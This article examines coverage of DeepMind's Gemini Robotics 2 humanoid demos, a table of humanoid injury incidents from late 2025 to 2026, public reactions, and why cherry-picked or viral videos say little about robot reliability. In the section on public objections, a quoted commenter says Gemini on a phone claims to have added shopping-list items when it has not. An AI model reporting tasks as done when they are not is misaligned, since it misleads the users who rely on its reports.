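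Bloomberg treated dexterity as the unsolved problem. Its story, which The Star ran as *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026), emphasized Rao's remark that true dexterity is still a distant goal. Bloomberg also reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought a string of robotics start-ups in the early 2010s and later wound down much of that work. It accurately described the scores for the trash bag and the ziplock bag as relatively low, but the only score it printed was the highest, 92% for unscrewing a bulb.

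The Verge and Engadget mostly described the videos. Roth's *Google DeepMind’s new AI model can control a robot’s entire body*, in The Verge, repeated DeepMind's caveat about speed and added that in the garage demo, Apollo 2 instructs the two-armed robot to put tools in a bin. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* was "fairly skeptical" of such videos, but reported Google's promise that this one contained "real-time footage" of "fully autonomous" robots. It also pointed out that DeepMind had trained the model for every task in the video, and that a mistake by a heavy robot could kill someone.

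The specialist press was less critical than one might expect. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) followed the company's announcement closely, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* was a short notice, and neither included a success rate.

Of these outlets, only The Next Web printed any of the low scores. It reported 44% for the trash bag and 40% for the ziplock bag, crediting South Korea's Chosun Daily, and called DeepMind "unusually frank about the limits". It left out the two lowest, 36% for screwing in a bulb and 32% for the dustpan. The low scores probably got little coverage partly because DeepMind put them in charts, where a reporter working from the text of the announcement would have missed them.

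None of these stories mentioned the viral failures. Ars Technica's *Google reveals Gemini Robotics 2.0, promising improved dexterity and safety* (2026) came closest. It contrasted DeepMind's goal of a generalist robot with years of popular videos of robots that engineers had programmed just to run, dance and backflip.

### The failures people were watching

The best-known humanoid failures from late 2025 to September 2026 involved robots from several makers, controlled in several different ways. None of the reports mentions a DeepMind model.

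| Date | Robot | What happened | How it was controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | Tesla Optimus | Fell backwards | Probably by a teleoperator |
| December 2025 | Unitree G1 | Kicked a man in the groin | Copied the man's own movements |
| Early 2026 | Unitree G1 | Fell, thrashed and bloodied a man's nose | Unclear |
| 3 February 2026 | Humanoid in a Chengdu shopping mall | Collided with an elderly spectator, and both fell | Unclear |
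| March 2026 | Dancing humanoid in a Shaanxi mall | Struck a child in the face | Apparently a set routine |
| 1 June 2026 | Probably a Unitree G1, in Urumqi | Kicked a boy in the stomach | Reportedly a set routine |
| Summer 2026 | Neura Robotics 4NE1, in Taipei | Collapsed on stage | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Unitree humanoid in a Hubei museum | Kicked a five-year-old girl, who lost four teeth | Unclear |
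| September 2026 | Humanoid in a Russian electronics shop | Kicked and punched a customer | Unclear |

At least one of these accidents had little to do with a robot's own decisions. In December, the G1 was imitating a man in a motion-capture suit when it copied his kick after a delay and hit him, according to Mugglehead's *Martial arts tech fail*. The Optimus fall looks similar. Popular Science reported that just before it fell, the robot seemed to move like a person taking off a virtual-reality headset, which some companies' operators wear to control humanoids. Tesla has admitted to using teleoperation at past events, but it didn't respond to the magazine's questions about this one.

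A robot that replays a stored dance can hurt someone without malfunctioning, because it may have no way to detect who has stepped into range. According to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-written summary from the international organisation's AI incident tracker, the robot injured the child because it didn't detect the child and carried on with its routine. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* blamed the Urumqi kick on poor crowd control around a scripted martial-arts performance. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, was less certain, noting the lack of clear barriers but saying that nobody had established the exact cause.

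The worst injury in the table came after DeepMind's release. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that the museum's operator reached a settlement with the girl's family. Her injury also came from a martial-arts demonstration, almost three months after the one in Urumqi, so evidently not every venue had responded to the known hazard by keeping children at a distance.

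Falls have more varied causes. Futurism described a humanoid that tripped on a step while performing to Michael Jackson's "Billie Jean" at an event in Shenzhen in May 2026, after which a technician dragged it off the stage. The robot in Taipei, which used Qualcomm hardware, collapsed beside an executive of the chipmaker. TechSpot wrote that it went down "like it had been shot". Qualcomm told Tom's Hardware (2026) that a communication glitch had triggered a "safe-collapse", in which the robot lowers itself to its knees. If so, the video shows both a fault and a safety system responding to it, which a viewer can't easily tell apart.

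Catching a falling humanoid can be worse than letting it drop. The injured man in Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* appears to be the robot's operator, who had tried to hold it up.

The Russian case is the hardest to interpret. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) describes it as an attack that followed a push. A robot swinging its limbs to recover its balance can look as if it is fighting, or an operator could have triggered a preprogrammed kick, and either explanation is more likely than anger.

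These cases are poor evidence about vision-language-action models such as DeepMind's, since a robot replaying a dance doesn't interpret a scene or an instruction. They are more useful as evidence about the hardware, because a humanoid can fall on or hit someone whichever software controls it. Several of the incidents happened in malls and other public places where nobody had kept the crowd back.

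The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* described a debate over whether such accidents were growing pains or a sign that the technology was immature. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, a weightlifting robot stumbled into the judges' table, according to Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026). Failures are normal at a contest that pushes machines to their limits, so this stumble is less worrying than a fall during a rehearsed song in a shop.

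### What people objected to

DeepMind's release drew more than 550 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The reaction on Slashdot was smaller and more anxious, with several references to science-fiction disasters. One commenter there complained that Gemini on a phone claims to have added things to a shopping list when it hasn't. A robot can fail in the same way if its planner marks a step as finished when it isn't.

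The sharpest complaint about the videos came from a Reddit user who wanted long continuous shots instead of "sizzle reels with 5 second shots". Hackaday (2025) had already asked in April 2025 how "cherry-picked" the examples were in the video for the first Gemini Robotics. Google's promise that the footage is real-time and autonomous addresses the charge of fakery, but a clip could still be the best of twenty attempts. The published success rates better address the suspicion of cherry-picking, at least for the tasks they cover.

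Commenters usually answered complaints about slowness by saying that a household robot can take all day as long as it finishes before its owner comes home. At a tenth of a person's speed, an hour of tidying would take ten hours, roughly a working day with a commute. But this only works if the owner can leave the robot alone. One commenter worried that an unsupervised robot would rip out a water line and flood the house. A robot that needs help every few minutes would also save no time. Speed matters more in a factory, where other work may be waiting.

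A Reddit user argued that software causes the delay, because robots move much faster when people pilot them. Rao's explanation that the machines pause to think also suggests a software cause, although the need to balance limits a walking robot's speed too.

Others took the low scores as evidence against the whole approach. One commenter thought the 36% score for screwing in a bulb supported the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubts that vision-language-action models will power future robots. Someone replied that language models had scored 36% on many benchmarks 18 months earlier and now scored 100%.

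A single score of 36% doesn't settle the argument for either side, because it could come from a flawed method or from a good method with too little training, and the same model unscrewed bulbs 92% of the time. The comparison with language models is also weak, because they learned from existing text, while people have to record most robot demonstrations. The reported gains of Gemini Robotics 2.5 less than four months later favour the optimists somewhat. If scores stopped rising as DeepMind added data, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

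The final gains in reliability may also be the slowest. A commenter who compared slow robots with fast ones said that folding T-shirts correctly 90% of the time is easy but 99% is far harder. Going from 90% to 99% means eliminating nine out of every ten failures, and those that remain are often unusual cases.

The bluntest critic on Hacker News dismissed most of what DeepMind showed as "glorified pick and place", and complained that the robot often failed and was more complicated than the work required. The critic preferred a competitor's video of a teleoperated humanoid climbing out of a car while holding a container, because the movement was difficult and the company could record training data while the robot worked. Defenders replied that humanoids can go wherever people already work, without anyone rebuilding the workplace. That argument is stronger for stairs and cramped kitchens than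 for the flat floor in DeepMind's watering-can demo.

A blog post by eesel AI, which sells customer-service software, compared the latest releases from five robot developers and found that only DeepMind had put absolute success rates for individual tasks on its launch page. The post argued that critics were punishing DeepMind for its openness, and that rivals might respond by publishing only videos. The concern is reasonable, although Physical Intelligence and Toyota Research Institute have also published robot failure rates. DeepMind's openness also had limits, since its promotional text advertised tasks its robot usually failed.

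### Why neither kind of video measures reliability

A company chooses which attempts to show. If a robot succeeds with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one success on film in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that screws in a bulb on 36% of attempts, the July score, has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and so of producing a usable clip. For a robot that succeeds 92% of the time, the chance is nearly 100%. A viewer who sees one bulb go in therefore learns almost nothing about which of the two robots is in the video.

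Short clips add to the problem because each can come from a separate attempt. A video that shows Apollo 2 unscrewing a bulb, tying a trash bag, sealing a ziplock bag, screwing in a bulb and using a dustpan needs only one success at each. To do all five in a single take, at the July rates, the robot would succeed

0.92 × 0.44 × 0.40 × 0.36 × 0.32 ≈ 2%

of the time. This is why the Reddit user's request for longer shots makes sense. A company that films until it succeeds would need about 54 takes on average, so a long unbroken video is harder to get by luck, though a patient company could still get one.

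Viral failure videos have the opposite bias, because people rarely share performances in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose 10,000 humanoids each perform once a day, and one performance in 10,000 ends in a fall. People could then post a new fall every day on average, although each robot would fall only about once in 27 years. Tens of thousands of humanoids are now in use, many as entertainers, so a steady supply of such videos could come from either reliable or very unreliable robots.

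DeepMind's clips show that its model can make a humanoid walk, bend and put down a can. The videos of the injuries in Urumqi and Hubei show that a humanoid can hurt a child in a public place. Viewers can't estimate how often either happens without knowing the number of attempts.

### What to check in a robot video

A few questions help with almost any demonstration. For DeepMind's July videos, some of the answers are public.

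| Check | Why it matters | DeepMind's July videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playback speed | Fast playback hides slow movement | Google called the main video real-time, but On-Device 2 clips run "at various speeds" |
| Cuts | A cut can hide a failed attempt or a person resetting the scene | Viewers complained of very short shots |
| Autonomy | A person or a stored routine may be controlling the robot | "Fully autonomous", according to Google |
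| Number of attempts | One success may follow many failures | No count for the clips, but separate charts give success rates |
| Training | The robot may have practised with the same objects | DeepMind trained the model for the tasks shown |

Playback speed is the easiest to check without the company's help. An object dropped from 0.9 metres should land in about 0.43 seconds, so if it lands in a tenth of a second, the clip is running at about four times normal speed. People walking in the background are a rougher guide. Autonomy is much harder to judge by eye. A gesture like the one in the Optimus video can reveal a human operator, but a careful operator leaves no clue, so viewers mostly depend on a clear statement from the company. "Autonomous" should also mean that nobody chose each movement in advance.

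When a video shows a humanoid failing, it helps to find out which robot it was, who or what was controlling it, and whether it was doing ordinary work or a stunt. The full video may also show a push, a step or a person walking into range just before the accident.

Epoch AI, a research group, judges robots by how often they succeed, how they fail, how fast they are compared with a person, what they cost, and whether their skills carry over to new settings. It rates a skill with severe constraints as "significant limits in lab". To reach the next level, "validated in lab", a robot must show most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability, so a single successful clip can support only the lower rating.
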